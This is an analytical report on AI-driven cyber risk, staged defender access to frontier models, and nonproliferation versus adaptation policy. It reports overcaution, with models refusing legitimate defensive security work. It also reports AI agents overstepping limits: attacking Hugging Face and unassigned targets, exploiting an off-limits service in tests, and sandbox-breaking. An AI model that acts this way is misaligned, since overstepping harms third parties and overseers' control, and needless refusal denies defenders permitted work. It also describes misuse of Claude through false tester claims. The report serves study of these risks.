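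In *Anthropic Mythos*, Steve Blank, an entrepreneur who writes about technology and defence, argues that defenders cannot wait for things to settle down. He says organisations coped with earlier shocks, such as Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013, because each happened once and they had years to adjust. He expects AI attack tools to keep improving exponentially, so that there is "no stable equilibrium to return to". By his estimate, a defence that is sufficient today would be eight times too slow in a year and 64 times too slow in two, which implies that attackers' capability doubles every four months.

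That conclusion applies to defenders who keep using traditional tools. Blank hopes that AI-driven defence will "create a new equilibrium". His arithmetic also fits some kinds of attack better than others. Searching twice as fast does not turn up twice as many flaws in a program that has hardly any left. But attackers who use stolen passwords or trick employees don't depend on software flaws, and patches can't stop employees from being tricked. Chauvin therefore expects break-ins by AI agents to remain a problem long after unpatched flaws have become scarce. He thinks these break-ins could raise the cost of cybercrime to vulnerable people tenfold or more.

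Lohn collected nine arguments that defenders have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that attackers do. Some describe opposite sides of the same situation. For example, an attacker needs only one success, but each attempt has to get past every layer of defence. Judging by the PaperCut campaign, AI has already weakened one of the defenders' advantages, the time it takes to carry out an attack. It could strengthen another, the defenders' ability to observe their own networks, because people can read only a tiny fraction of what a large network records.

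Lohn's list of attackers' advantages includes defenders' greater bureaucracy and their need to keep systems running reliably. Better models alone will not remove either. A hospital, for example, still has to decide who may restart its computers and when. Lohn calls his individual judgements preliminary and concludes that no single answer covers all of cyber conflict. His list is more useful for asking where defenders could catch up than for predicting whether they will.

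### One window after another

If models keep improving, defenders may face a new window after closing the last one. AISI's tests on a hardened network called Zero Energy suggest this could happen quickly. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol could not break into the network, but its Astra models could. A typical successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Help Net Security.

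The network was easier to attack than a well-run company's because nobody was watching for intruders, one of Windows' main protections was off, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better start than AISI had intended. Still, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks unaided. He expects open models with comparable abilities during 2027. An organisation that had just finished preparing for attackers with something like Mythos Preview would then have to prepare for attackers with better models.

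In the three-date model, there is no break between successive windows if each lasts at least as long as the time between advances. For example, a new level of capability might appear every 6 months and reach attackers 6 months later. If defenders need 9 months from its first appearance to prepare, each window lasts 3 months and is followed by 3 months of relative safety. If they need 12 months, each window opens just as the previous one closes. If they need 15, the windows overlap.

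Later windows may be less dangerous than earlier ones. If Chauvin is right about how many flaws Mythos Preview found, future models will have fewer left to exploit in the same programs. Some defensive work also keeps its value as models improve. For example, a company that takes an unnecessary system off the internet does not have to do it again for the next model.

### The forecasts and their record

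The table lists several people's forecasts and whether each was about the start or the end of a window. Schneier's comes from a blog post on Microsoft's patches.

| Who and when | What they expected | Due | Start or end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Stamos, 7 April 2026 | Open-weight models catch up with the best closed models "in bug finding" in "something like six months" | Early October 2026 | Start |
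| Dario Amodei, 5 May 2026 | Chinese models match Mythos in 6 to 12 months | November 2026 to May 2027 | Start |
| Blank, 2026 | Unskilled attackers have tools like Mythos within a few months, and certainly within a year | 2027 at the latest | Start |
| Chauvin, 2026 | A "bumpy" 2026 and 2027 before AI's discovery of zero-days favours defence | After 2027 | End, for zero-days only |
| Schneier, 14 September 2026 | The number of flaws that AI finds rises, then falls | No date | Part of the end |
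| Peter Haigh, December 2026 | Open models match Astra's cyber abilities | During 2027 | Start of another |

Stamos and Amodei were both estimating tA, the date when attackers get the capability. Their six months are the time left to prepare, not the length of the window. Only Chauvin gives even an approximate end date. Combining his forecast with Stamos's would give a window of about 15 months, from October 2026 to the end of 2027. This estimate is very rough, and it leaves out the break-ins that Chauvin expects to continue.

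Measured by benchmark scores, Stamos's forecast came true slightly early. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, with the weights to follow in about two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, which tests how well models find known flaws, and beat the publicly available models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports that Mythos 5, which Anthropic restricts to vetted organisations, scored 83.8 per cent.

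Z.ai reported these scores itself, and nobody had verified them at the time. Some of the known flaws may also have been in GLM-5.3's training data. Z.ai's claim that its models have found more than 2,400 flaws in real software is more relevant, but it also comes from the company. The Firefox experiment is the best independent evidence that GLM-5.3 can find previously unknown flaws.

Stamos also said that once open-weight models caught up, "every ransomware actor" could find flaws and turn them into weapons at minimal cost. This claim has much less support. On ExploitBench, which tests the harder step of writing exploits, Z.ai reported 54.4 per cent for GLM-5.3 and 78.0 per cent for Mythos 5. Most attackers caught in 2026 were still using known flaws or stolen passwords.

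Amodei's forecast can't be judged yet, because its range runs until May 2027. GLM-5.3's score on ExploitBench is close to the 57 per cent that CAISI reported for Mythos Preview, though different testers produced the two results. On the broader index that Lee and Barry used, GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models, which would probably put it a little short of Mythos Preview. On either measure, the evidence is closer to the short end of Amodei's range.

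He was also setting a deadline for defenders, who had "roughly that amount of time to fix all these vulnerabilities". If they met it, he said, they could end up safer than before. Almost six months later, Anthropic knew of patches for only about an eighth of the flaws it had reported to open-source projects. Attackers seem to be getting the capability about when he expected, but the repairs are well behind schedule.

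Access has spread roughly as Blank predicted. In a post about GLM-5.3-flash, a smaller open-weight model from Z.ai, the blogger jyn argues that almost anyone with some savings can run it day and night. ARTEX was also free to download. But Blank also predicted that attackers would need no expertise, and the incidents of 2026 do not show this, because an experienced attacker ran the best-documented campaign.

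Chauvin forecast a "bumpy" 2026 and 2027, and 2026 has been difficult enough to fit, with the PHP flaws and the PaperCut campaign as the clearest examples. But that forecast is easy to meet, and the harder test of his view is whether zero-days become scarcer after 2027.

Forecasts of how much harm follows once attackers have access are even harder to check. In the autumn of 2026, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview's weights in April. When he wrote, GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed. A few weeks later, in what some people called "Black October", a rush of critical flaws emerged in software including PHP and the programming platform GitLab.

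In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his argument but admitted he was nervous about it. He conceded that "fine" was too mild a word for anyone who had not expected a period of turbulence. October is weaker evidence against him than it may seem, because defenders found the PHP flaws and few confirmed break-ins followed in the next three weeks. But the quiet month before it gives his argument little support, since victims often discover break-ins much later.

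### Signs that the window is closing

If the same amount of searching turns up fewer severe flaws, the window may be closing. The total number of flaws is a poor guide. Microsoft fixed 570 in its July 2026 update, about 620 in August and about 972 in September, and Schneier takes this rise as a sign that AI is helping defenders more than attackers. He expects such numbers to keep rising and then fall as the models run out of flaws to find, but he does not know when that will happen.

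A rising total of discovered flaws can hide progress. If Microsoft searched twice as hard for the September update as for July's, it found about 15 per cent fewer flaws for the same effort. A better test would be to run the same model on the same program every few months, with the same budget, and count the severe flaws it finds. Testers would also have to run the newest model. If the old model finds almost nothing but the new one finds dozens of severe flaws, defenders have dealt with the danger from the old model, but another window may be about to open.

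The number of flaws that attackers exploit also matters. In 2025, the American cyber-security agency CISA added about 240 flaws to its list of those being exploited, while about 4,000 were rated critical, the highest severity level. Chauvin attributes most of this difference to attackers' lack of time. AI could remove that limit, and the number of exploited flaws would then rise towards the number of critical ones. If the number of exploited flaws stayed low or fell while capable models were freely available, that would be a good sign for defenders.

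**Shorter installation times.** The NCSC now advises organisations to patch within hours, but the median time in Verizon's data was already over a month and rising. Blank proposes that each organisation measure the time between identifying a needed change and putting it into operation, and treat whatever causes the delay as a fault to repair. The slowest organisations deserve as much attention as the typical one, because attackers can choose their victims. The measure also has to include machines that cannot take updates, or the average will improve while they stay exposed.

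**Falling losses** are the most direct sign, since the window closes when the risk returns to its earlier level, but they are also the hardest to interpret. Victims conceal break-ins, and one enormous theft can dominate a year's total. Losses may also fall temporarily because police arrest a gang or criminals find something more profitable to do. A fall would be much more convincing if it lasted several years, reached small organisations as well as large ones, and came with fewer severe flaws and faster patching.

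The signs of whether the window is closing may also conflict. If Chauvin is right that AI-run break-ins will continue after the supply of unpatched flaws runs out, software could become much more secure while losses kept rising. The window would then have closed for zero-days but stayed open for attacks that use stolen passwords or deceive employees.

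## Giving defenders access first

Under staged access, a developer gives a capable model to selected defenders before, or instead of, the general public. The defenders find and fix flaws while attackers don't yet have a model as capable. Meanwhile, the developer works on safeguards and gives more people access as they improve.

Suppose a developer finishes a model in January, attackers will get an equally good one elsewhere in July, and defenders need nine months of work with such a model to prepare. If the developer releases the model to everyone in January, attackers can use it at once and the window lasts nine months. If the developer keeps it secret, defenders cannot start until July, when attackers get their model, so the window still lasts nine months. If only defenders get the model in January, they finish in October, three months after attackers get theirs, so the window lasts three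 months.

The example assumes that attackers have to wait until July, that defenders repair what they find, and that nobody leaks access. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak have tested all three assumptions.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Glasswing on 7 April 2026. According to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 11 founding partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to about 40 other organisations. Most were American. Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others depend on, so that one repair would protect many users. It also offered $100 million in usage credits for the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

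In May, Anthropic said it had not released the model publicly because no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. It planned to add partners in consultation with the American and allied governments, and to offer similar models to everyone once it had better safeguards. The White House reportedly opposed one plan to admit another 70 organisations. Anthropic was still expanding the programme by early June, according to *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026). *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (Free Press Journal) reported that the new members included a few unnamed organisations in India.

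The same month, Anthropic released its next model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for paying customers in general, blocked risky requests about security and biology. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with some of those blocks removed, and only vetted organisations could use it. Within days, the US Department of Commerce cited national security and told Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from both, according to tv3.lt's *Nauji „Anthropic“ DI modeliai*. The government lifted the limits on Fable after Anthropic added filters that caught more security tasks. Mythos 5 came back later for a smaller group of users, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.

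By November, both models had reached version 5.2. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable still blocks requests for exploit writing and penetration testing (trying to break into a system to find its weaknesses). The older Opus 4.8 answers those requests instead. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60 per cent fewer security requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust, which would mean that Fable 5.1 had been blocking many harmless requests.

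Organisations in the United States and abroad can apply for Mythos 5.2 through a verification programme. Anthropic keeps their conversations for 30 days by default to look for misuse, according to Quick Online Tips' *What Is Claude Mythos?* (2026). Businesses with a Claude Enterprise subscription can use Mythos without that vetting, but only inside the code-scanning tool Claude Security. In seven months, Anthropic went from admitting about 50 organisations to selling a limited form of access by subscription.

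### Daybreak

OpenAI started with broader access, releasing its general models to the public with safeguards. It relaxed those safeguards for approved defenders under a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. In May 2026, it added a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber for riskier work, such as authorised penetration testing. From June, individual developers who used its most permissive models had to turn on extra account security, according to Neowin (2026).

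The two companies' policies differed partly because of what they believed about their models. In its safety documentation for GPT-5.6, OpenAI argues that broad access could let defenders secure their systems first, because the model seemed better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. OpenAI adds that this opportunity may narrow as models get better at attacking. Anthropic had held back Mythos Preview because it was already so good at writing exploits.

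On 10 August, OpenAI divided Daybreak into two tiers:

- **Daybreak Blue** gives approved defenders general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, without the outer filters that screen security requests. OpenAI recommends it for most defensive work, including reviewing code, analysing malware and responding to break-ins.
- **Daybreak Red** gives access to models that OpenAI has trained specifically for security, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber. It is for people who need to write exploits or test systems by attacking them.

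OpenAI verifies applicants' identities, monitors how they use the models and makes them declare that their work is authorised. Since 1 September, it has also required individual users to have a hardware security key, so a thief cannot get in with a stolen password alone. The hackers who used Claude for espionage in 2025 had told the model that they were security testers. Identity checks make such a lie harder, but an approved tester could still misuse the model, so monitoring matters too.

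Many organisations will never apply to either tier, so OpenAI also lets companies such as CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks build its models into the security products they sell, as Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* describes.

### What refusals cost defenders

Security requests are hard to divide into safe and dangerous ones. OpenAI's announcement includes a prompt for a program that gets around a Mac's password store and decrypts a browser's cookies. A tester might need the program to show a client that its computers are vulnerable, but a thief could use the same code to take over people's accounts.

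OpenAI built an internal test from advanced requests of this kind and measured how often each model completed them:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Out of 1,000 such requests, the ordinary model would complete 15 and GPT-5.6-Cyber would complete 950. Removing the outer filters made almost no difference, because Sol's own training makes it refuse. But OpenAI mostly tested the kinds of request that Sol tends to refuse, so the result understates how much Blue helps with everyday defensive work. The test also measures only how often a model will help, and OpenAI designed it to show that its new model refuses less.

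The models differed much less in ability. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than Sol at exploiting known flaws on ExploitGym, but Sol did better on the harder ExploitBench under the standard conditions. Sol also did better on a test of finding and reporting flaws, apparently because GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports. Red's main advantage was therefore that its model would do the work. A criminal who passed the checks for Red, or stole a member's account, would get the same help.

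A refusal is most useful when an attacker has no good alternative. If attackers can download a model that rarely refuses, blocking a request on a closed model may do little more than inconvenience defenders. Some security researchers say that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). This is a good argument for relaxing a restriction once open-weight models can do the same task, but a much weaker one when only the best closed models can do it.

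### Access to Astra's cyber functions

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, the first of its models to reach that level. It had rated GPT-5.6-Cyber "High". Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) explains that a model at the "Critical" level, given the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them across several well-protected systems without a person directing each step. OpenAI delayed Astra's release and added restrictions, including stricter isolation and encryption of the stored model.

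The ordinary version of Astra refuses some security requests, but according to Mathrubhumi, vetted defenders can get a less restricted one through Daybreak. On 5 November, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security work, which it also rates Critical. Being an approved defender was not enough to get this model, OpenAI's strongest for security. Only selected Daybreak Red customers could use it at first, though OpenAI planned to extend it to the whole tier, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports.

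OpenAI had also strengthened its checks for stolen credentials and unauthorised actions. After its agents broke into Hugging Face that summer, it had to worry about what approved users' models might do, as well as the users themselves. In one test, GPT-6 Cyber could exploit a service that its instructions put off limits. It left the service alone in 99.93 per cent of runs, and in all of them when it also had OpenAI's safety instructions. Without those safety instructions, an organisation that ran 10,000 such tasks could expect about seven violations.

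### Was Mythos ahead?

Early access helps defenders much less if everyone else already has an equally good model. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (June 2026) called the programme "a fantastic PR move" and said it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He also complained that Anthropic would not release the details outsiders needed to check its claims. Schneier gave no test results, and a reader replied that without the missing data he could not be sure either.

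Anthropic had conceded part of the point two weeks earlier. It wrote that many publicly available models could already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones, and were worse at exploiting them. The disagreement is therefore mainly about the hardest flaws. The outside tests that spring put Mythos Preview ahead on exploits. XBOW, an independent security company, also called it a "significant step up over all existing models" on a test of website attacks, though the quotation comes from Anthropic's own update.

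That lead over OpenAI was brief. By early May, GPT-5.5 had completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack in two of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). With so few attempts, a difference of one success means little. In June, Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reported that GPT-5.5-Cyber had scored 85.6 per cent on CyberGym, slightly above Mythos 5's 83.8. That test uses known flaws, so it does not show which model is better at finding new ones.

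For staged access, defenders' lead over attackers matters more than their lead over OpenAI. Because OpenAI's models have safeguards, open-weight models are a better guide to when attackers caught up. Judging by Kimi K3, announced in July, and GLM-5.3, due for download at the end of August, Glasswing's first partners had a lead of perhaps three to five months over attackers who relied on free models. Schneier's criticism is a good reason to doubt that the model was as exceptional as Anthropic claimed, but it does not show that early access was useless.

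Defenders also need a new head start with each new model. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said that each round of work with Claude had left "fewer, subtler bugs to find" in Firefox, yet Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the discovery results of Mythos 5.1. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 more high-severity flaws in the browser. Whoever had those models first had a new advantage, even against software that defenders had been searching all year.

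### Turning the head start into repairs

A few months of early access is not long if repairs are slow. In late May, Anthropic knew of patches for about 14 per cent of the serious flaws it had reported to open-source projects. In early November, its public dashboard showed patches for about 12 per cent of reported flaws of all severities. Companies that control their own code did better. Anthropic reports that Palo Alto Networks' latest release contained more than five times the usual number of patches, and that several partners were finding flaws over ten times faster than before.

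OpenAI offers open-source maintainers more help with repairs. In its Patch the Planet programme, security experts check what the models find and test a fix before the maintainers have to review it. By the beginning of November, the programme had covered 65 projects and produced 1,885 findings and 661 patches, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak*. Maintainers had accepted 458 of the patches.

That is about 24 per cent of the findings, roughly twice the share on Anthropic's dashboard in November. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because OpenAI's total includes unchecked findings, whereas Anthropic counts only flaws it had already reported, across many more projects. But maintainers accepted 69 per cent of the patches that OpenAI's programme produced, which suggests that they will accept outside help if it comes as a tested patch.

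### Unauthorised access to Mythos

Staged access can also fail if unauthorised people gain access to the model. On 21 April, two weeks after Glasswing began, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that unauthorised users had reached Mythos Preview. Anthropic said it was investigating a claim of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", according to SingerLewak's *Anthropic's Mythos Preview* (2026). By 29 April, the company had not named the vendor, explained how the users got in or said whether anyone had compromised its own systems. Just Security later treated the intrusion as established, but neither account describes the intruders using the model in an attack.

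If the report is right, the breach was much less serious than a theft of the model's weights, because Anthropic can close an account or cut off a vendor but could not recall a stolen copy. Still, the incident is evidence that a programme's suppliers and contractors can be weak points even when its members are trustworthy.

The risk of a leak grows as more organisations get access. Suppose each organisation has a one in a thousand chance of leaking access each year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then about 5 per cent with 50 organisations and about 63 per cent with 1,000. Admitting more defenders can still be worthwhile, but a developer needs better monitoring for 1,000 organisations than for 50.

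A capability can also leak through a model's answers. Anthropic says rivals distil Claude on an industrial scale. It also says the techniques now used in Fable 5.2 cut the data these rivals collected by 90 to 99 per cent. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this, and the remaining data might still be enough to teach a narrow skill.

### Who gets left out

In the example at the start, an organisation without early access has to wait until July, just as it would if the developer had kept the model secret. It may benefit from repairs that others make to shared software, but only once it installs them. Until then, others' early access can make it less safe, because each published fix gives attackers a clue to a flaw the organisation still has.

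Just Security points out that schools, hospitals and utilities often cannot afford good defences, or depend on old systems that no longer get patches. It predicts that many will move to cloud services run by the few large companies that have early access. They would probably be safer there, but a failure at one of those companies would affect far more people.

Early access went mainly to American organisations, and European allies asked why a private American company was making decisions that affected their national security. The June order against foreign nationals showed that Washington could also take access away. Companies in China and Russia could expect no early access at all. According to Just Security, this would make Chinese developers more eager to copy American models but might also encourage Beijing to negotiate over AI security.

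Both developers have since widened access. OpenAI committed $1 billion on 3 September to subsidised access, training and technical support, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. Local governments, community banks, non-profit groups and open-source maintainers are among those who can apply. By mid-November, OpenAI had also given its security models to NATO, the EU's cyber-security agency ENISA and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland, according to its *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. Ukraine was using Daybreak to protect civilian infrastructure.

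These steps answer part of the objection, but the $1 billion is a commitment and does not show how many small organisations have become safer. A hospital with nobody to install patches needs someone to install them more than it needs a better way to find flaws. Access through a security company's product may suit it better than its own account, if it can pay for the product.

### Selling the warning and the remedy

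Anthropic and OpenAI both gain if customers believe that powerful AI attackers are coming and that only equally powerful AI can stop them. Anthropic's Claude Security runs on Mythos. In November, OpenAI began offering agents that test a customer's web applications for weaknesses and agents that prepare repairs for engineers to review (Help Net Security, *OpenAI’s Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes*, 2026). Even the subsidies partly serve to introduce new customers to a product. OpenAI's subsidised access lasts six months, after which a town that has come to depend on it may have to pay.

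Anthropic also launched Mythos 5.2 shortly before a planned stock-market listing that it hoped would raise up to $100 billion. A reputation for building models too dangerous to release may help a company sell shares, though it may also attract regulation.

The companies can reply by pointing to decisions that cost them money. Anthropic did not put Mythos Preview on general sale, and OpenAI delayed Astra. OpenAI also says it is using a significant amount of its computing power to find and fix open-source flaws for free. These decisions make it unlikely that the danger is only a sales pitch, but they do not show that the developers have judged its size correctly or that their products are the best use of a defender's budget.

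Independent evidence supports some of their claims. ENISA and CERT-EU, the EU institutions' own security team, used several frontier models to look for flaws in 27 software projects. Maintainers assessed 88 of the possible flaws and confirmed 95 per cent as genuine. OpenAI cites this review in support of Daybreak, but the figure covers all the models used, so it does not show that defenders needed the restricted ones. Most of the evidence for staged access likewise consists of counts of flaws and patches. A better test would compare break-ins at organisations with early access to those at similar organisations without it.

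## Slowing the spread or adapting to it

Early access gave a few dozen organisations a lead of some months over most attackers, but many repairs to open-source software took longer. Governments and developers can respond by delaying attackers' access to a capability, or by helping defenders get more done before attackers have it. Hardly anyone in the debate wants only one of these, but people disagree about how long anybody can hold a capability back, what the downsides of trying are, and where most of the money and political effort should go.

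### Three barriers against attackers

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the fullest case for holding capabilities back. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that a technology with both good and bad uses should spread freely if it favours defenders, but that governments should restrict it if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. They put biology in the second group because treatments lag behind new pathogens, and critical infrastructure because a power grid may run software that nobody has patched for years. They don't think attackers have the advantage in frequently updated programs such as Chrome.

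Their plan has three parts:

- **Chips.** Anyone selling high-end AI chips would need a licence that names the buyer, and inspectors would check that the chips stayed where the records put them. New firmware could make a chip report its location and shut down if smugglers moved it.
- **Weights.** Developers would protect their models against terrorists, and against employees who might publish the weights on principle. The plan does not demand protection against the most powerful states, which the three think would take years and drive away foreign researchers.
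- **Safeguards.** Models would refuse dangerous requests from strangers but help virologists and others whose identity and purpose the developer had checked. Governments would test the safeguards, and developers would by default share liability if somebody used their model to cause serious harm.

They also want countries to agree not to publish the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

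Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect any one barrier to hold, so they rely on several. This works well only if an attacker has to get past all of them. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and removes its refusals avoids the second and third barriers at once, which leaves only control of chips, and people can rent those by the hour. The agreement on publishing weights therefore matters more to the plan than its place in the paper suggests.

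### Why lasting denial gets harder

Toner thinks each of these measures could have a place, but not as a way of keeping a capability from terrorists indefinitely, because the cost of reaching a given capability keeps falling. A government can find out who is building the most advanced models by watching the few companies with enormous computing clusters. But to keep people from getting one particular ability, such as help with making smallpox, it has to watch more people every year.

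*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) illustrates how quickly the cost of training an AI model to a given capability can fall. By one estimate, training the language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. At that rate, a capability that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in four years and $10,000 in eight.

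Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could start by monitoring a few enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to monitor everyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains a little uranium. Controls would become more invasive and less effective.

She supports keeping new frontier models private while open equivalents follow months or years later, and she wants everyone to use that adaptation buffer urgently. Her examples include training the operators of critical infrastructure, building new defensive tools with the best models and planning how an economy would recover from a major cyberattack. She offers these as illustrations and says she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

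The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Hendrycks and colleagues write that nonproliferation is "not a permanent solution" and that it buys time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment, though they give only a short paragraph to using that time, after a chapter on gaining it. Toner treats their plan as one to deny access indefinitely, but she has also found that many people who argue for nonproliferation say, when pressed, that they want a delay of a year or two. The two sides still disagree about what happens afterwards, because neither the chip controls nor the ban on publishing virology models has an end date.

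Toner doesn't claim that adaptation will work. If several new kinds of misuse arrived within a few years, along with economic disruption, international turmoil and AI systems that people could not control, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances." She also cautions that the buffer could be too short to adapt to even one threat. That concern looks more serious now that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months. But it does not automatically favour denial, because fast progress would also make each capability cheaper sooner.

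### The case against extraordinary powers

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan object mainly to the powers a government would need to slow the spread of AI. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens companies that did not cause the harm, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The more of these criteria an intervention meets, they argue, the stronger its justification has to be.

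Nuclear nonproliferation relied on controlling uranium, and it still took an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. Hendrycks and colleagues think governments can limit the spread of AI capabilities by controlling chips in the same way. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that AI has no equivalent bottleneck, because the basic techniques are widely known and other developers match new capabilities within months. To keep capabilities from spreading, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, license new releases and perhaps control what researchers publish. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters to say how far they would take these restrictions. They also warn that a single breakthrough that made training much cheaper could defeat the controls, and that the damage would be worse if nobody had prepared for it.

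People who favor adapting cite the US attempt to restrict encryption software in the 1990s. The government limited exports, sought a way to read private messages and investigated a programmer for releasing his code. It later dropped most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. This is a good warning against restricting tools that find software flaws, which defenders need as much as attackers do. It is a poorer guide to restricting a model that could help design a pathogen, because encryption mostly protects its users.

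They propose building resilience instead. For software, they want experts to use AI to test the systems of schools, hospitals and power grids, and they want rewards for reporting flaws to cover more than technology companies' products. They accept that evaluating models before release could give defenders useful time, and they regard export controls on chips as a modest intervention. They also concede that the early internet was a rough transition, when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites.

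The weakest point in their case, which they raise themselves, is that resilience requires legislators, agencies, local governments and private companies to work together. They think the American government is bad at this, and a president can restrict a few AI companies much more easily. DNA screening took 17 years to get from voluntary guidance to binding rules, which supports their doubts about the government but not their hope that it can build resilience. Delaying the spread of AI would also gain little if the government could not organise the defences in that time.

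### Limits on open-weight models

In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to ban open weights, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The signatories acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that defenders need models comparable to those that attackers use. Hugging Face's experience that month supports this argument. After the break-in, it turned to open-weight models because advanced closed ones had misclassified its investigation as an attack and refused to help.

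Programmes such as Daybreak partly address this objection by relaxing safeguards for approved defenders. But an organisation in an emergency may not have time to apply.

The letter's signatories also said that openness makes it easier to develop safeguards. Anthropic's Dario Amodei replied that the opposite seemed at least as likely. The developer of a closed model can ban a user and repair a safeguard that fails. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards on an open-weight model are "effectively meaningless". Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since Amodei's company sells closed models and many of the signatories benefit from open ones.

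The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that restrictions now pose a greater risk to innovation and liberty than open models pose to security. Open models are often cheaper and easier to adapt, and they make it harder for a government to control access to information. A ban would take these benefits from everyone in order to stop a few. However, publishing a model's weights too soon is a harder mistake to correct than waiting too long, because a developer can still release weights it has held back, but nobody can recall them after release.

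At present, a law that bound only American developers would do little to shorten the window, because attackers could get new capabilities almost as soon from Chinese models such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. The law would also leave American defenders with fewer models to choose from. For software, the Chinese government's decisions about open weights may therefore matter more than the US government's.

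Those decisions are uncertain. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, but the second of his four points on AI was about security and control. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concludes that the government has not decided how to balance the two. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (Thorbecke) describes a later proposal for Chinese export controls as a sign that Beijing could cut off the supply, even if it has no plans to do so now.

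The United States also faces limits in slowing the spread. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can reduce these risks only at the right chokepoints. Chips for training the next model are an obvious candidate. It is also unclear whether model weights count as speech under American law. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system should include free-speech protections either way.

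The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* suggests a compromise. Leading AI companies want an exemption from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against theft and other security threats. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent evaluations of the risks. A schedule would help defenders plan, since they would know roughly when to expect each release, but it would put pressure on the evaluators to finish on time.

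The case for limits is stronger in biology than in software, because physical defences take much longer to reach people. A narrow rule about virology would also leave most uses of open models unaffected. Somebody would still have to decide which models the rule covered, and developers in every important country would have to comply.

### Pacing the frontier

On 12 September 2026, two months after the attack on Hugging Face, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed slowing the most advanced AI development itself. In 2023, Elon Musk and others had called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Amodei (2026) says that pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much from the extra months. He now thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

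He changed his mind because AI was speeding up the development of its own successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents could take over computers across the whole internet. His plan was to put independent evaluators inside AI companies, have democracies coordinate limits on the pace of AI development, and then seek an agreement with authoritarian governments.

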